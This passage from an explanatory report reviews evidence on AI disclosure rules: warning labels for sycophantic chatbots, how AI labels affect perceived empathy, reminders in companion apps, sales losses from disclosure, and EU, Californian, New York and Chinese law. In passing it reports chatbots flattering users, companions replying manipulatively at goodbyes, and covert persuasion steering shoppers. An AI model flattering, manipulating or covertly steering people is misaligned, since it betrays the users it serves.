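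Warnings about flattery have had a similarly limited effect. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot that took their side in a real quarrel. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. A stronger banner, warning that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong, lowered trust in it but did not reliably make people less sure they were right or more willing to apologise.

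The title slightly overstates the findings. The researchers decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter, but the margin of error for the stronger warnings' effect on people's belief that they were right reached about 0.2, so a small benefit remains possible. The difference in wording may also matter, since the banner warned only that the chatbot "may" flatter, while the campaign's instructions described exactly what the chatbot was doing to readers.

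### Comfort from a labelled reply

People can judge an argument without knowing who made it, but comfort depends partly on believing that somebody cares. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, found that replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, but that people felt less heard when they learned a reply came from AI. According to the summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two kinds of reply did equally well when both were labelled truthfully, so the label roughly cancelled out the advantage of the AI's better wording.

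*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* describes a study that varied both who had written a medical reply and who readers thought had written it. Readers found the chatbot's replies more empathic than the physicians', whoever they thought had written them. They also found both kinds of reply more empathic when they believed a physician had written them. Chatbot replies that readers attributed to a physician got the highest ratings.

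People may still value a reply less when they are told that a human and an AI wrote it together. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labelled as AI's about 0.27 standard deviations less empathic, and about as much less reliable, than advice labelled as a human's. Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI was rated no better than advice labelled as AI's alone. The labels didn't change how easy people found the advice to understand.

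Comparing an AI label with a human label may exaggerate the effect of a disclosure law, because the law adds a true label to a message that had none. The comparison is most realistic where readers would otherwise assume a person was writing, as on a clinic's message service.

Here disclosure can take away something that people value. They may lose less in a longer exchange, since the same summary cites research in which talking about feelings for 25 minutes brought emotional benefits whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human. There is also a strong argument for disclosure that doesn't depend on comfort. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that people preferred a human's empathy when given the choice, and a service that hides its chatbot makes that choice for them.

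### Reminders in companion apps

Users of companion apps have usually chosen a chatbot knowingly, but regulators hope that regular reminders will keep them from becoming attached. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, dispute this in an opinion paper published in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes their argument.

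Researchers point out that people in relationships with chatbots know what their companions are and become strongly attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge or tease them. Confiding brings people closer, so reminding them that the chatbot isn't human might deepen the bond. Being reminded that their one source of support is not a person might also distress people who already feel alone. The researchers warn that in the most extreme cases, a reminder could worsen suicidal thinking.

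The argument about confiding is uncertain, because PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports the opposite of what it would predict. People may tell a machine more when they fear being judged, and a supposed human more when they want understanding. If so, reminding people that they are talking to an AI could increase confiding in one conversation and reduce it in another.

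Other researchers think reminders within the chat could help, and note that some users don't know that chatbots aren't real (UBC News, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, 2026). *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, argues that a single notice is not enough because the apps encourage long, frequent and intimate use.

The experiments with banners offer some indirect evidence. A notice stayed on the screen throughout both the policy chat and the conversations about quarrels. It did not noticeably make people feel colder towards the chatbot, and it did not stop those with a quarrel from feeling understood and cared for. This supports Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's doubt that reminders loosen a bond, and there was no sign in the conversations that the notice strengthened it either. But the participants were adults who met a chatbot for one short session,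 so the results can't rule out harm to an isolated teenager who has talked to the same companion for a year.

To settle the question, researchers would need to randomly vary how often existing users receive reminders, follow them for months, and measure loneliness and distress as well as time on the app. Laestadius thinks researchers also need to learn when to pause reminders, since one that is harmless in a chat about films could hurt someone in a crisis.

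### Why disclosure matters more on the telephone

Disclosure can't have much effect on people who already know they are dealing with an AI. The customers in the sales experiment presumably took the undisclosed chatbot for a person, since it sold as well as the best workers. Almost everyone in the policy chat knew it was an AI, and most borrowers who answered the Chinese lender's AI calls probably did too.

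Learning that a message came from an AI isn't enough to change how people respond to it. When Gallegos and colleagues left a message unlabelled, only 31% of readers thought an AI had written it, and 39% thought a human had. The label therefore gave many readers new information, but it did not change how much the message persuaded them. Readers can judge an argument for paying student-athletes without knowing who made it. The source matters more when a caller asks for a stranger's time, because the request relies on the courtesy people owe one another. It also matters more when someone takes comfort from a kind reply.

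Attachment doesn't seem to depend on surprise or argument. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, it grew over four weeks even though every participant knew they were talking to a language model. A notice can correct users who believe they're talking to a person, but most companion users don't believe that. It also wouldn't do much against a companion's manipulative replies when users say goodbye.

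Timing matters most when disclosure changes how people listen. A customer who learns at the start that the caller is a program discounts everything it says, while one who learns at the end has already formed an opinion and can only reconsider it. When shoppers who had chosen a book over a $1 bonus learned that a chatbot had steered them, only about 5% switched to the bonus.

### What disclosure costs a seller

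An effect that large on sales gives companies a strong reason not to tell customers they are talking to a chatbot. Temple University's Fox School of Business, where two of the sales researchers worked, titled its account of the findings *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don’t reveal it’s a chatbot*.

Suppose a lender's chatbot makes 10,000 calls without saying it is an AI and sells 500 renewals at a profit of €40 each, earning €20,000. If disclosing first cut sales by 80%, it would earn €4,000. A lender that disclosed would then earn €16,000 less per 10,000 calls than a competitor that didn't. This is the best economic argument for compulsory disclosure, because a rule that binds every seller removes the advantage of hiding the AI.

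A disclosure rule has to be enforced to protect people. *AI Act update enforcement begins as the Digital Omnibus reshapes the timeline*, from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, gives the maximum fine for breaking the EU's disclosure duty as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a company made an extra €3 million a year by concealing its chatbots and expected a €15 million fine, concealment would be profitable if regulators had less than a one-in-five chance of catching it each year. As synthetic voices improve, customers will be less able to notice a breach and report it.

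The covert chatbot in the bookshop sold fewer sponsored books than the one that openly labelled them, 41% against 56%, because subtle persuasion was weaker. Few people noticed the covert persuasion, so a shop worried about complaints might prefer it, but one interested only in immediate sales would do better to label the books and push them openly.

Admitting that the campaign chatbot was an AI did not hurt the campaign, but publishing the chatbot's instructions halved its influence and turned people against it. Companies therefore have little to lose from a rule that text chatbots must say they are AI, and more reason to resist a rule that they must disclose their purpose.

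### The duties in force in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI. Providers must tell users no later than the first interaction. Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* explains that they need not do so where it is obvious from the circumstances that the system is an AI. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 and, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026), applies to old systems as well as new ones.

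The article also requires organisations that use AI to disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. Providers must add machine-readable marks to what their systems generate. This rule has applied to systems already on the market since 2 December.

The evidence supports the rule on timing, which prohibits the late disclosure that softened the fall in sales. It also suggests that the rule will matter most for convincing voices on the telephone and least for ordinary chatbots, which almost everyone already knows are machines. The exception for obvious cases fits that finding. The duty to label text has weaker support, because labels lowered belief in true headlines as much as in false ones and did not make readers harder to persuade. Exempting reviewed text at least lets publishers avoid a label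 that, in the medical experiment, made joint work seem no better than the machine's work alone.

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to give a clear notice if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human, and suggest a break. Under New York's companion law, in force since 5 November 2025, adults must also receive reminders, at the start of an interaction (though not more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues.

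California's rule for adults follows the evidence more closely, since it applies where people might mistake an AI for a person. Reminders every three hours appear only in very long sessions, so Kirk and colleagues' participants, who talked for minutes a day, would never have seen one. Only the heaviest users will see them, and those users may include the isolated people Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about. The suggestion to take a break may be the more useful half of California's message, because teenagers already know they are talking to an AI.

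China's internet regulator took a broader approach in its December 2025 draft rules on humanlike AI services. The draft required a clear notice that the user was dealing with an AI, pop-up reminders when a user showed signs of dependence, and a prompt to pause after two hours of continuous use. It also barred emotional companionship services from obstructing users who wanted to leave. This last provision addresses the manipulative farewells directly, but the effects of the reminders are least certain for the dependent users who would receive them.

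Telling people that they are talking to a machine doesn't tell them what its owner wants from the conversation. Some other rules deal with purpose. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* reports that Utah's law limits the use of a chatbot to advertise products to its users. The EU requires political advertisements to name their sponsors. That regulation doesn't cover persuasive chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest applying the same reasoning to them. They add that a company could misstate its chatbot's purpose, so regulators would need the power to check the statement against the chatbot's actual instructions.
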